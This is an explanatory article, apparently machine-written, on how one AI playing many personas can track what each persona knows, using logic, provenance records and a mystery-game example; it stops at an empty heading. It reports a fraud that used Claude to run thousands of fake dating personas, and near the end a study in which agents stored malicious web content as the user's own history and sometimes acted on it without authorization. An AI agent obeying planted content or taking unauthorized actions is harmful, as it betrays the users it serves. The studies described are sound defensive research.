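# How one AI could keep track of what each of its personas knows

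## What does it take for one AI to play many people who know different things?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The same model can play both a ship's captain and a tax inspector, and people may talk to each one separately. Each of these characters is a persona. The operator is the system that controls all the personas, together with whoever runs it, and it may have access to everything anyone has told any of them.

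A persona should speak only from what that person could have learned. Five actors playing five parts have separate memories, but one model playing all five has access to what every persona knows, so the separation has to come from somewhere else.

Game designers run into this problem early. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the game keeps a record of the whole scene, including who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and passes it to a model that speaks as one character. The model's input therefore contains more than the character should know. Simulated societies have the same problem. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) recounts how the 25 characters in Generative Agents, a simulated town built in 2023, organized a Valentine's party among themselves. Researchers could not use such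 a town to study how an invitation spreads if every character knew about it from the start.

An assistant with many users is a less obvious case. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement about ChatGPT, describes a background process that condenses a user's past chats into a memory and supplies it to new ones. The service has hundreds of millions of users, and the assistant should draw only on the past of the person it is talking to, so it is in effect a different persona for each of them. Fraud and influence operations raise the problem too, since one operator may speak as thousands of invented people.

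For example, in a small mystery game, one model plays Ada, Ben and Cleo, and a human player questions them. Someone told Ada that the safe was opened at nine. Ben saw that only Cleo was in the house at nine. Cleo knows that she opened the safe. Ada does not know who was in the house, and Ben does not know when anyone opened the safe. The operator has all of this information.

### How a model speaks as a persona

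When the model writes as Ada, it draws on three stores of information. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory research, calls them parametric memory (what is stored in the model's weights), working memory (the text in front of the model), and explicit external memory (whatever a surrounding program has saved and can look up).

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold its general knowledge and stay the same whichever persona is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a model after its first phase of training to an author who has to imagine the minds of many characters. It includes a short story passage written by an early-stage version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the passage, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has wanted the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm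 reference. Writing this requires keeping track of what David knows and Linda does not, so the model can already keep two characters' knowledge separate before anyone asks it to play a part. But the passage also tells the reader David's secret, as fiction does, and a model speaking as Linda must not reveal it.

A language model's context, the text it is given, determines which character speaks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how this works. A language model is a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text given the first n fragments. A program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. To create a character, a programmer starts the context with a script containing a brief description of the character and some sample dialogue, with the speaker's name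 before each line. A plausible continuation is then whatever someone of that description would say. Later conversation is added to the context and can extend or overwrite the original description. To switch from a character called Ada to one called Ben, the program replaces Ada's script with Ben's.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show that a model settles very little beyond what is in the script. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas the model produces answers that fit its earlier answers without choosing an object. If the player has it generate the final reveal a second time, it will sometimes name a different object. Similarly, unless Cleo's input states that she opened the safe, whether she did is undetermined, and two runs of the same interrogation could end with different culprits. In both cases, the solution is for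 the program to write the secret down where the model can read it and the player cannot.

Stored memory extends the same idea over time. A context has a limited length and a persona's past soon outgrows it, so a program saves records of conversations and copies the relevant ones back in. Du formalizes the step, and without its time subscripts the formula is:

a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

Here x is the incoming message, M is the stored memory, R picks out the records that bear on the message, and g stands for the current goals. The model, π, turns all of this into a reply or other action, a. A further step updates M with what has just happened. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, adds that retrieved documents must join the prompt, and so become part of the model's current context, before the model can use them. This matters for personas because a stored note about the safe has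 no effect on what Ada says until a program copies it into the prompt, after which it is as available to the model as anything in her script.

### Where excess knowledge comes from

Some of the knowledge a persona should lack comes from training. Suppose the mystery takes place in 1925. The model's weights contain much of what has happened since, and changing the script doesn't remove it. Shanahan and colleagues describe the reverse case, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which names France, the 2018 winner, as champion, as a well-informed person in 2018 would. An operator who wants a 2018 persona from a newer model needs the same answer from weights that also contain the later result. The operator can keep a document out of the input, but has no comparably simple way to set aside part of the weights for one reply.

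Another persona's conversations are a second source if the personas share a memory. In Du's formula, M could be Ada's memory alone or a common store for all the personas. With a common store, a question to Ada about nine o'clock may well bring up Ben's sighting, because retrieval commonly works by similarity and his record is also about nine o'clock. A single long transcript of everybody's conversations has the same effect without any retrieval.

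Once such material is in the input, the model may have a character use it, as Zhang's opening example shows. A game character who does not understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the model, which can translate the sentence, has the character reply that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse. Zhang observed the same failure with private messages that the character could not read, though how often it happens varies enormously between models.

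Inference is the third source. If one input contains both Ada's fact and Ben's fact, the model can work out who opened the safe, although neither Ada nor Ben could do so alone and neither has ever said it. Shanahan and colleagues remark that the simulator, their word for the model together with the machinery that runs it, has at least the combined capacities of all the characters it can produce. Its knowledge can exceed the sum of theirs, because an operator holds every persona's facts and can also derive things that no single persona's facts support.

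### Leaks and omissions

A leak occurs when a persona says or acts on something it had no plausible way to know. Ada leaks Ben's fact if she remarks that Cleo was alone in the house at nine, or if she keeps quiet but goes straight to search Cleo's room. Zhang also tested for leaks through action by having characters choose between two places to search, and found that a fact outside the character's knowledge shifted the choice.

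Whether an answer is a leak depends on the persona's belief state, meaning what the persona is supposed to believe at that moment, true or false. If someone had lied to Ada and said ten o'clock, Ada should answer ten. If the model had her say nine instead, it would be leaking the true time, which she doesn't know.

An omission is the opposite error, in which a persona lacks or withholds something it should know. For example, Ada, who should know about the safe, tells the player she has heard nothing about it. Cleo is a slightly harder case because she has good reason to lie to the player, and lying well is part of her role. But if she then plans her next move as though she had never been near the safe, the model has lost track of something she knows.

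Omissions can begin in the memory system, before the model writes anything. Du describes how programs that repeatedly summarize old conversations tend to lose rare details, so that a critical instruction from the first day may survive one round of summarizing but be gone by the third. Ada's nine o'clock is this kind of detail, since she heard it only once and the game depends on it.

A persona that answers every question with "I couldn't say" never leaks, but it is useless. Zhang therefore measures both leaks and "permitted use", the share of replies in which a character uses a fact it is entitled to use. This measure shows the flaws in some remedies that would otherwise look good. In one, the model itself cut the scene down to the character's point of view before replying. Across six models, this lowered permitted use by 28.6 percentage points for speech the character understood and by 41.2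 points for private messages it could read. With Qwen3.8-27B, the filtered scene contained only the fact that someone called Casey had said something in Japanese, even when the character understood Japanese, and permitted use fell from 86% to zero.

A system like that has replaced one failure with another. Someone playing a mystery needs Ada not to know what Ben saw, but also to remember what she heard about the safe. Either error spoils the player's deduction. Models can do well at both, since five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked and still used permitted facts in about 99% of the replies where they were allowed to.

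### A dating network with thousands of personas

Ada, Ben and Cleo are three personas with one player. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a fraud with thousands of personas. An app studio in China, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages from invented people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, and roughly 2.36 million messages. That averages at most about 500 messages per persona and 94 per person.

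Even if each of those people had talked to only one persona, the operator would have had to keep 25,000 histories separate. If a persona had brought up something a user had confided only to a different persona, it would have made the same mistake as Ada repeating Ben's sighting.

The studio also mixed real people into the same feed, about one for every three AI personas. These gig workers handled the live video calls and social media follows, which Claude could not. A weaker model from another company suggested three replies for each of their text messages, and the one the worker tapped took precedence over any reply Claude was producing at the same time. A conversation could therefore have more than one author, and each needed the others' earlier messages to write the next line. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar mixture in a network from Cambodia,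 which posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and combined manual prompting of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot.

Anthropic found that the instructions to Claude in the GTG-15001 exchanges read like those of a normal role-play or companion app, and that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible in any exchange. A fraudulent dating persona and a suspect in a mystery game can look much alike in the model's input.

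Anthropic does not describe how the studio kept the personas' memories apart, or say whether it seriously tried to. It also gives no count of leaks or omissions. The case is good evidence of how many messages one operator can send in the names of invented people, and at that volume even rare errors would add up. But it does not show whether the personas kept to what they should have known.

The users' accounts help only a little. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’*, an article from October 2026, quotes two men who had used Romi, one of the apps. One noticed that replies drew on details of his job, but any match could have read those on his profile. The other recalled conversations about shared music and about a match's children and work, which felt personal to him. He grew suspicious because the matches were too alike. He sent them all the same request for a date or a video call, and they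 all answered that they would rather stay on the app. Neither man described a match who knew something she should not have. CNA could not verify when the two were talking to an AI and when to a real person.

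## When could a persona plausibly have learned a given fact?

A dating match who seems to know too much about a man may have remembered an earlier chat or guessed from the hours he keeps. No one can call her remark a leak without first deciding what counts as a plausible way of knowing.

### Access, belief, speech and action

The word "know" can refer to having access to a fact, believing it, saying it or acting on it, and a persona can do some of these without the others. Suppose a letter giving the hour of the theft has lain unopened on Ada's hall table since breakfast. She has access to the fact but does not believe it, because she hasn't read the letter. After reading it, she may still not believe the fact because she thinks the writer is a liar. If she does believe it, she may tell no one but still change her plans because of it. A persona can also say something she doesn't believe,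 as when Cleo tells the player that she was in the garden all morning, which she knows to be false.

Access here means the persona's access. The operator has the text of the letter from the start of the game, but that doesn't affect what Ada may say. Whether something a persona says or does is a leak depends on the persona's access and beliefs. Someone checking Ada's reply has to work backwards from her words to a belief that would explain them, then to an event that could have given her that belief.

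### Knowledge as what someone can rule out

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, offers an exact standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the usual approach to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. On this approach, a person's information divides all the ways things might be, which logicians call possible worlds, into those that fit the information and those that do not. She knows a fact if it is true in every world that fits. In the notation of Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*:

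(M, s) ⊨ Kᵢφ if and only if (M, t) ⊨ φ for every t such that (s, t) ∈ 𝒦ᵢ

Here M is the model, s is the actual world, and 𝒦ᵢ is the set of pairs of worlds that agent i cannot tell apart. The agent knows φ when φ is true in every world it cannot tell apart from s.

Fagin and colleagues find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to agents that aren't people, such as wires in a computer. The designer ascribes this knowledge from outside, and the agent need not be able to answer questions about what it knows. This suits personas well, since we can work out what Ada knows without deciding whether she has a mind.

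In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a paper about networks of computers, Halpern and Moses (1990) require an agent's knowledge to depend only on its local history, which is the information it started with and the events it has observed since. The agent's view is whatever it retains of that history, and it cannot distinguish two situations that give it the same view.

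Adding a gardener as another suspect in the mystery game gives a small example. Suppose everyone knows that Cleo and the gardener each spent an hour alone in the house, one at nine and the other at ten, and that one of them opened the safe during their hour. That leaves four possible worlds, and the first is the actual one.

| Time of the theft | In the house at nine | Culprit | Can Ada rule it out? | Can Ben rule it out? |
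|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Cleo | Cleo | No | No |
| Nine | Gardener | Gardener | No | Yes |
| Ten | Cleo | Gardener | Yes | No |
| Ten | Gardener | Cleo | Yes | Yes |

Ada knows the time, but she still has two possible worlds with different culprits, so she does not know who did it. Ben knows who was in the house at nine, but he does not know who did it either, for the same reason.

Knowledge in this model is always true, because an agent can never rule out the actual world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Hintikka and Fagin and colleagues treat this as the defining difference between knowledge and belief, which can be false. If someone deceives Ada by telling her the theft happened at ten, she considers possible only the two worlds in which it did, neither of which is the actual world. If she then hears what Ben saw, she should accuse the gardener.

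### The operator knows what the group would know

If the undeceived Ada and Ben compared notes, only the actual world would survive, and both would know that Cleo did it. Before they talk, the pair have what logicians call distributed knowledge of the culprit. The definition takes the worlds that no member of the group G can rule out:

(M, s) ⊨ D_G φ if and only if (M, t) ⊨ φ for every t such that (s, t) ∈ 𝒦ᵢ for all i in G

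Fagin and colleagues describe a group's distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows. Halpern and Moses make this exact by defining the group's joint view as the list of its members with each one's view, and showing that the group's distributed knowledge is what a single agent with that joint view would know. An operator that keeps everything anyone has told any persona is such an agent. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (2025) still uses the definition, applying it to the computers in a network that have not crashed.

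No member has this knowledge until some event provides it. *Learning What Others Know* (2021) describes how distributed knowledge becomes actual knowledge if the agents share all their information. So Ada can name Cleo as the culprit only after some exchange with Ben. She doesn't learn Ben's fact just because the operator has both.

Halpern and Moses also consider processors that share a memory and whose knowledge is based on its contents. In that system, every member knows whatever any one member knows and whatever the group could work out together. Personas that draw on a single store are in the same position, so by the logician's standard Ada would know whatever Ben knows.

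The same paper provides a test for what a persona says and does. A processor in a network can act only on its local information, and Halpern and Moses define a protocol as a function from a processor's history to the messages it sends. Identical histories therefore produce identical behaviour. Ada has the same view whether Cleo or the gardener was in the house at nine, so she should behave the same way in both cases, or with the same probabilities if her replies involve some chance. If she searches Cleo's room when Cleo is guilty and the potting shed when the gardener is, her behaviour depends on something outside her view.

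### Why a perfect reasoner is a poor model of a person

Suppose that one fact, and the principle that a second follows from it, are both true in every world Ada considers possible. Then the second fact is also true in all those worlds, so by the definition she knows it. Repeating the step gives her every logical consequence of what she knows, however remote. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Real people don't have it. For example, readers of detective stories usually have the clues well before the last chapter and still don't know who did it.

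Hintikka wrote in 1962 that one cannot infer that a man knows something merely because it follows from what he knows, since he may not see that it follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two later ways of handling this problem. One adds "impossible" worlds, which contain contradictions that the agent has not noticed. The other, awareness logic, distinguishes implicit knowledge, which includes all the consequences of what the agent knows, from explicit knowledge, which includes only those the agent is aware of.

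Awareness logic fits personas better, because an operator can set awareness separately for each one. Suppose a retired judge and a ten-year-old hear the same testimony, and only the judge notices that two witnesses contradict each other. A language model writing as the child may notice the contradiction too. If the child then announces it, the model's inference has leaked into her persona, even though she heard all the testimony. But the logic doesn't determine which consequences a ten-year-old would see, so someone still has to decide that.

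### People forget where they learned things

An operator could avoid all this by letting Ada use a fact only if her provenance record has an entry for it. Halpern and Moses mention a similar interpretation, in which a processor knows only what appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage. The rule is easy to check, but it holds Ada to a stricter standard than people meet, since they know many things without being able to say how they learned them.

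Psychologists use the term source monitoring for how people attribute a memory to something they saw, heard, read or imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework that covers several ways this can fail. In cryptomnesia, for instance, a person mistakes a remembered idea for a new one of their own. In other cases, people absorb fiction into what they believe is fact. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the milder example of telling a joke to the person you heard it from.

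The formal model also allows for forgotten sources. Halpern and Moses point out that a processor never forgets if its view is its complete history. If its view is only its current state, and two different histories could have led to that state, it cannot tell which of these "possible pasts" was its own. Likewise, Ada may be sure that the theft was at nine but not know whether she heard it from the cook or the constable.

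Philosophers have argued about whether such beliefs are reasonable. In an example from Alvin Goldman, Sally read in a newspaper that broccoli is good for her and still believes it, although she has forgotten the article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* sets out the main explanations of how her belief could still be justified. Reliabilists hold that it is justified because memory is a reliable process, while others hold that seeming to remember something is itself a reason to believe it. Both sides accept that people often keep a belief after losing its source, so an operator does not have to choose between them.

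Goldman also imagines a second Sally, who has the same belief and the same feeling of remembering but got the belief from a disreputable tabloid. Neither Sally can recall where she read it, but Goldman holds that the difference in their pasts still counts. The same applies to leaks. Ada can say "I forget who told me" about the hour of the theft, because someone did tell her. It would be a leak if she said it about Cleo being alone in the house and Ben had told nobody. The two answers sound equally natural, but only the first is about a fact that could have reached her, whether or not she can describe how.

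### Six hard cases

Ada may know what was in yesterday's newspaper although nobody recorded her reading it, because an adult who lives where the paper is on sale could well have done so. The exception is if her history makes that unlikely, for example because she was at sea. She could also have missed the paper, so it would not be a mistake for her not to know. The operator can choose either, but must then keep to that choice. If Ada tells the player that she hasn't seen a paper all week, she cannot quote the front page a minute later.

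A rumour takes more steps. Ben tells the cook, the cook tells the postman, and the postman tells Ada. If each telling independently had an even chance of happening, this chain had a one in eight chance of reaching Ada, although a village has many such chains and the odds improve as days pass. Each teller must have heard the story, had an occasion to repeat it and been willing to do so. After three tellings, Ada might plausibly have heard that someone saw Cleo about the place that morning, but she is much less likely to have heard the exact hour or that nobody else was there. She would also have learned only that people are saying this, and she might not believe it.

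A persona can guess a fact without any route to it. Ada may say that she bets it was Cleo, and with two suspects she will be right about half the time. Whether this is a real guess depends on how the operator produced it. It is real if Ada would have been just as likely to name Cleo had the gardener been guilty. If she names whoever is guilty, it is a leak, even if she calls it a hunch. No single answer would reveal the leak.

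Some hunches are better than guesses because they rest on training. Suppose Ada is a retired locksmith who looks at the safe and sees no scratches around the lock. She could plausibly feel sure that the thief had the combination before she can explain why, because she has seen the evidence and her training lets her recognize what it means. But her training helps only with what the evidence can show. An unscratched lock would not give her a feeling about the hour of the theft, and if she had never seen the safe, she could not draw on her training at all.

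The record can credit a persona with too much knowledge as well as too little. Suppose the log shows that the cook told Ada a year ago where Cleo keeps a spare key. Under recorded acquisition, Ada knows this permanently, but a real person might have forgotten it within a week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on the prevailing view, human memory, at least for events, normally generates new content rather than returning what was stored unchanged. Ada might therefore have forgotten where the key is, or remember it in the wrong drawer. How likely this is depends on what the fact meant to her. Few people would forget within a year that their brother had died, so it would be an omission if Ada did.

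A persona can also learn something from silence, even though nobody has told her anything. The standard example is the muddy children puzzle, which Fagin and colleagues analyze. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows about his or her own forehead. Both say no. Alice now reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. He didn't know, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when the father asks again, both say yes. With k muddy children, all the children say no the first k − 1 times the father asks, and the muddy ones say yes the next time.

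Alice was able to learn about her own forehead from Bob's failure to say yes only because she knew that Bob had heard the father, was truthful and could reason. Fagin and colleagues note that if she doubted his honesty, she could not answer even the second time. Real silences seldom meet these conditions. Suppose Ada is listening while Ben chats freely to the player about everyone's movements, but he changes the subject when nine o'clock comes up. Ada may conclude that he is hiding something, and if she knows he is fond of Cleo, she may suspect Cleo. She should not be certain that Cleo was alone in the house.

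### When conduct shows what someone knows

A wartime problem shows how much an action can reveal. Ultra was the codename for the intelligence produced by Allied codebreaking (Hinsley, 1992, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*). A decrypted message might give the route of a supply convoy. If the Allies then sank the convoy and the enemy could see no other explanation for how they had found it, the attack would suggest that someone was reading the messages. Histories of the war commonly describe a rule that commanders could act on Ultra only if another source could account for what they did. For example, a reconnaissance aircraft would first fly over the convoy in view of the ships' crews.

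In this story, the secret can come out without anyone saying anything, because an observer who knows roughly what the other side could have seen can compare that with what the other side does. A player in the mystery game can make the same comparison when Ada goes straight to Cleo's room. How strongly one such slip should count as evidence is a separate question.

Unlike the commanders, who had the knowledge and were hiding it, Ada is not supposed to have it at all, so giving her an excuse does not make her search legitimate. If she opens Cleo's door because the operator knows what is behind it, and then mentions a noise she heard, her behavior still depends on a fact outside her view. For the game to be fair, the noise has to be part of the story no matter who is guilty, and it has to be her actual reason for opening the door.

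### A working definition

A persona could plausibly have learned a fact by a certain moment if there is a believable history in which it did. That history must include everything already settled about the persona's life. Any events it adds should be ones that a person in that position would be fairly likely to experience without anyone recording them. By that moment, the persona must have perceived the fact, heard or read it, or made an inference within its abilities, and must still be likely to remember it. Guesses don't count as learning, but they are acceptable as long as the truth influences them only through what the persona could have learned.

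Plausible acquisition is a looser standard than the logician's because it requires only one believable history in which the persona learned the fact. In the logical model, an agent knows a fact only if it is true in every world that fits the agent's view. Plausible acquisition is tighter in another respect, since the persona is not assumed to know every consequence of what it has learned.

A single history has to account for everything Ada has said and done. If each fact were judged separately, the definition would allow her to know almost anything, since she could always have overheard a remark on a train. If her history required five such remarks on five trains, each with an independent one-in-five chance, the probability of all five would be 1 in 3,125, which is too low for a sensible game master to accept.

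The definition leaves open how clever Ada is, how good her memory is and how likely counts as "fairly likely". The right threshold depends on what the personas are for. A mystery game can set a low one, because its characters have lives offstage and players expect them to read newspapers. A simulation that measures how an invitation spreads through a town should accept only the routes it models, because unrecorded conversations would distort the measurement. An assistant with many users should be strictest about what people have confided to it, because it has no offstage life where it could pick up gossip, and a user whose secret reached a stranger would object even if the assistant might have guessed it.

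## What must be recorded about what each persona has learned and said?

If one believable history has to account for everything Ada says and does, the operator needs a written record of it. Transcripts of every conversation contain most of that history, but they don't show how Ada interpreted what she heard, and rereading months of them before each reply would be slow. The operator can instead keep a provenance record of how, when and from whom she learned each thing.

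### The fields of an entry

Suppose the theft took place on Sunday, and on Monday the constable tells Ada the hour. Her entry might look like this.

| Field | Ada's entry |
|---|---|
| Content | The safe was opened at nine on Sunday |
| Time learned | Monday, 11 a.m. |
| Channel | Spoken, in Ada's kitchen |
| Source | The constable |
| Confidence | High |
| Noticed and understood | Yes |
| Since repeated to | Nobody yet |

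The content is what the constable told Ada, whether or not it is true. It should be as vague as what she heard, since "about nine" supports fewer conclusions than "nine". The time is when she heard it, which matters because on Sunday evening she could not yet have mentioned nine o'clock.

The channel affects who else might know. The cook could have overheard a remark in the kitchen, whereas Ada can reread a letter and someone else can find it.

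The source field should trace a claim back further than the last speaker. If the constable and the cook both tell Ada that it was nine, but the cook heard it from the constable, Ada has only one witness. She may not realize this, so the entry has to record the actual chain separately from the part she knows about.

The recorded confidence should be Ada's, not the operator's. If she only half believes the constable about the hour, she should speak with that doubt, even if the operator is certain. The record also needs a separate field for whether she noticed and understood something, because she can have access to information without forming a belief from it. The unopened letter on her hall table would be marked unread, and the Spanish conversation in Zhang's test would be marked heard but not understood. Either mark can change later, if Ada opens the letter or a friend translates the conversation.

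### Remembering whom you told

The last field records what a persona does with a fact after learning it, which its beliefs alone don't show. Cleo knows she opened the safe but has told the player she was in the garden. Her beliefs don't determine which lie she tells, so a model given only those beliefs and an instruction to lie could have her say on Monday that she was in the garden and on Tuesday that she was at church.

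When one persona tells another something, the program should also update both of their records. If Ben tells Ada what he saw, the program should add what he said to Ada's record and note in Ben's that he told her. If it updates only Ada's record, Ben may tell her the same story again as news. If it updates only Ben's, Ada will ask him about something he has just explained.

People seem to find it harder to remember whom they told something than who told it to them. In *Destination Memory*, Gopie and MacLeod (2009) had 60 students work through 50 facts, each paired with a famous face. Half the students told each fact to the face on the screen, and the other half read it as though the face were telling them. In a test they hadn't been warned about, the students then saw facts with faces and had to say whether the two had gone together. Students who had been told the facts said yes to 80% of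 the true pairs and 20% of the false ones, for a corrected score of 0.60. Students who had told the facts to the faces said yes to 74% of the true pairs and 30% of the false ones, for a score of 0.44. Both groups recognized the facts about equally well.

Gopie and MacLeod attribute this to speakers focusing on themselves and on getting the words out, which leaves less attention for the listener. In a second experiment, students who told the faces facts about themselves, such as their zodiac sign, scored 0.21, compared with 0.45 for those who told them general facts. In a third, students who said the famous person's name before telling the fact scored about 0.50, compared with 0.36 for those who did not.

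Later studies have not always found the gap. In *Source and destination memory* (Lindner, Drouin and colleagues, 2015), people read sentences to two examiners and listened to sentences from them. They were significantly worse at remembering whom they had told than who had told them in only one of three experiments, the one in which telling was more demanding. *Source and destination memory in face-to-face interaction* did find the gap, but people remembered the information itself better when they had told it than when they had heard it. El Haj's review, *Destination memory* (2023), describes a study in which people were better at remembering whom they had told about themselves than whom they had told general facts, the opposite of Gopie and MacLeod's second result. El Haj also cautions that most of this research uses pictures of faces in a laboratory.

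So the human weakness depends on circumstances, and a program need not share it, since it can record whom it told something as easily as where it learned it. If a persona's memory lacks a record of what it has told to whom, probably nobody designed a field for it.

### Conclusions need records too

Ada also draws conclusions from what people tell her. If a fact she relied on turns out to be wrong, the program has to find everything that depends on it. Researchers in artificial intelligence built truth maintenance systems to do this in the 1970s and 1980s.

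In Jon Doyle's 1979 system, every statement is either "in", meaning currently believed, or "out". The system stores each inference as a justification with two lists of statements. The justification is valid when everything on the first list is in and everything on the second is out. The second list allows for exceptions, so Ada can believe that Ben read the clock correctly as long as "Ben misread the clock" is out. When something changes, the system rechecks the justifications until every statement that is in has valid, non-circular support.

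This produces a single justified set of beliefs, which suits one reasoner that sometimes changes its mind. An operator with three personas would need three such systems, or would have to mark every statement again whenever a different persona spoke. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a similar problem in programs that look for faults in electronic circuits. These programs have to compare explanations that contradict one another, but systems like Doyle's could consider only one at a time and had no efficient way to return to an earlier one.

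De Kleer's solution was to label each statement with every minimal set of assumptions from which it follows. In one of his examples the label is {A, B}, {C}, {E}, so the statement holds for anyone who assumes A and B together, or C alone, or E alone. The set {A, B, D} would not appear, because D adds nothing. To find out whether a statement n holds under a collection of assumptions E, the program needs only a subset test:

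n holds in E if and only if L ⊆ E for some set L in the label of n

E can be what one persona has learned and accepted, although De Kleer's collections were rival hypotheses. Each L is then a support set, a set of recorded facts that are together enough to derive the conclusion. All the personas can share one store, and switching from Ada to Ben only requires switching E. The store can contain contradictions. If someone has lied to Ada about the hour, both "nine" and "ten" can be in it, and they conflict only for a persona who accepts both.

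The test shows what Ada could work out, but she may not work out all of it. The ten-year-old, for example, hears testimony and misses the contradiction in it.

### Which personas can name Cleo?

Let t stand for "the safe was opened at nine", h for "only Cleo was in the house at nine", and c for Cleo's act of opening it, which she remembers. The conclusion "Cleo opened the safe" has two support sets, {t, h} and {c}. We can find every support set by hand here, but doing so is much harder in a large game.

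Database researchers have an algebra for this kind of bookkeeping. In *Provenance Semirings* (2007), Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen gave each row of a database its own symbol and showed how to carry the symbols through a query to its answers. Joint use of two rows multiplies their symbols, and alternative routes to the same answer add. A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that behave much as they do for whole numbers, though subtraction may be impossible. The provenance of "Cleo opened the safe" is:

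t·h + c

We test a persona by substituting 1 for each fact it has and 0 for each fact it lacks, counting 1 + 1 as 1. At first Ada has only t, which gives 1·0 + 0 = 0, so she cannot derive the conclusion. Ben has only h, which gives 0·1 + 0 = 0, so he cannot derive it either. Cleo has c, so her total is 1 whatever else she knows, and she can derive it.

On Tuesday at four, Ben tells Ada what he saw and she believes him. Her total becomes 1·1 + 0 = 1, and she can now name Cleo. Ben's total stays at 0 because Ada did not tell him the hour.

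We can use the same expression to answer other questions by putting in different values. For times, multiplication takes the later of two times and addition takes the earlier. Ada learned t on Monday at eleven and h on Tuesday at four, and she never learns c, so the earliest she could have derived the answer is Tuesday at four. For confidence, we multiply as usual, and addition takes the larger value. If Ada is 90% sure of the hour and 80% sure of what Ben saw, and the two facts are independent, she should be 72% sure that Cleo did it.

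On Wednesday, Ben tells Ada that he misread the clock. His earlier statement combined two observations, that Cleo was alone in the house (s) and that the clock read nine (k). If the record stores them separately, h becomes s·k and the whole expression becomes t·s·k + c. Once Ada accepts the correction, her k is 0 and her total returns to 0. She still has s, so she still believes that Cleo was alone in the house at some point.

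| Who can derive that Cleo opened the safe? | Before Ben speaks | After he tells Ada | After he says he misread the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | No | No |
| Cleo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The operator's answer never changes, because the operator can also get it from Cleo's memory and knows that Ben read the clock correctly the first time. So Ben is either confused or protecting Cleo. If he is lying, his belief state stays the same and only the record of what he has said changes. Ada's record should keep his first statement, marked as withdrawn, because she will remember that he changed his story.

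The correction should change the beliefs of only the people who hear it. Suppose the operator also plays the cook, and Ada told the cook on Tuesday evening that Cleo did it. A truth maintenance system with one set of beliefs would withdraw that conclusion for everybody as soon as its support failed. But the cook has heard nothing about the clock. If she stopped suspecting Cleo when Ada did, she would be acting on a conversation she was not part of, which is a leak. Ada's outgoing record shows that she needs to correct what she told the cook.

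### What happens when a program summarizes the records

This bookkeeping works only if the separate entries are kept, and many AI memories replace them with summaries. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program writing a summary has to select what to keep before the questions are known. In the paper's example, "severe peanut allergy" becomes "dietary preferences", and the memory is no longer useful when the user asks whether a snack is safe.

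Zhu and colleagues counted how often summary-based systems failed because they had lost evidence that a system reading the original conversations could still find. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, four existing systems failed this way on 14.7% to 23.3% of questions. One of them, Mem0, failed this way on 29.6% of questions on another test, LongMemEval.

Their remedy, TierMem, keeps the original conversations in a log that nothing can alter and links each summary to the pages it came from. A small model decides whether the summaries are enough to answer a question or the program should go back to the log. On the LoCoMo benchmark, TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 75.5% from summaries alone and 87.3% from always reading the log. It used less than half as much input text as always reading the log. When the program went back to the log, it was right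 81.7% of the time with the links and 77.5% without them. But the small model sent the program back for only 71.7% of the questions that needed the log. In a persona, many of the questions it missed would get answers that leave something out.

A summary can also keep a statement but omit its source. Suppose Ada's entry "Ben told me that only Cleo was in the house at nine" is shortened to "only Cleo was in the house at nine". If Ben later takes his statement back, the record no longer shows that this line came from him and needs correcting. If the program summarizes several personas' records together, the shortened line also doesn't show that it came from Ada's record.

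*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. An agent read outside material and wrote a memory of it, then used the memory in a later task. For example, if a web page recommended resuming a certain workflow, the agent could remember that workflow as the user's own. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a security test for agents, 95.8% to 100% of the memories written from malicious material presented it as the user's history or as something with similar authority.

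Those rates may overstate the problem in a more careful system, because they come from fairly small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and from a prompt that asked for helpful memories without asking the model to track sources. Even so, with Qwen2.5-3B, 99.0% of the memories had already lost their true origin, while the agent took the unauthorized action in only 8.3% of cases. This gap is worrying because an operator who watched only the agent's behaviour would have greatly underestimated how many memories had lost their origin.

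### Storing the origin where the model cannot rewrite it

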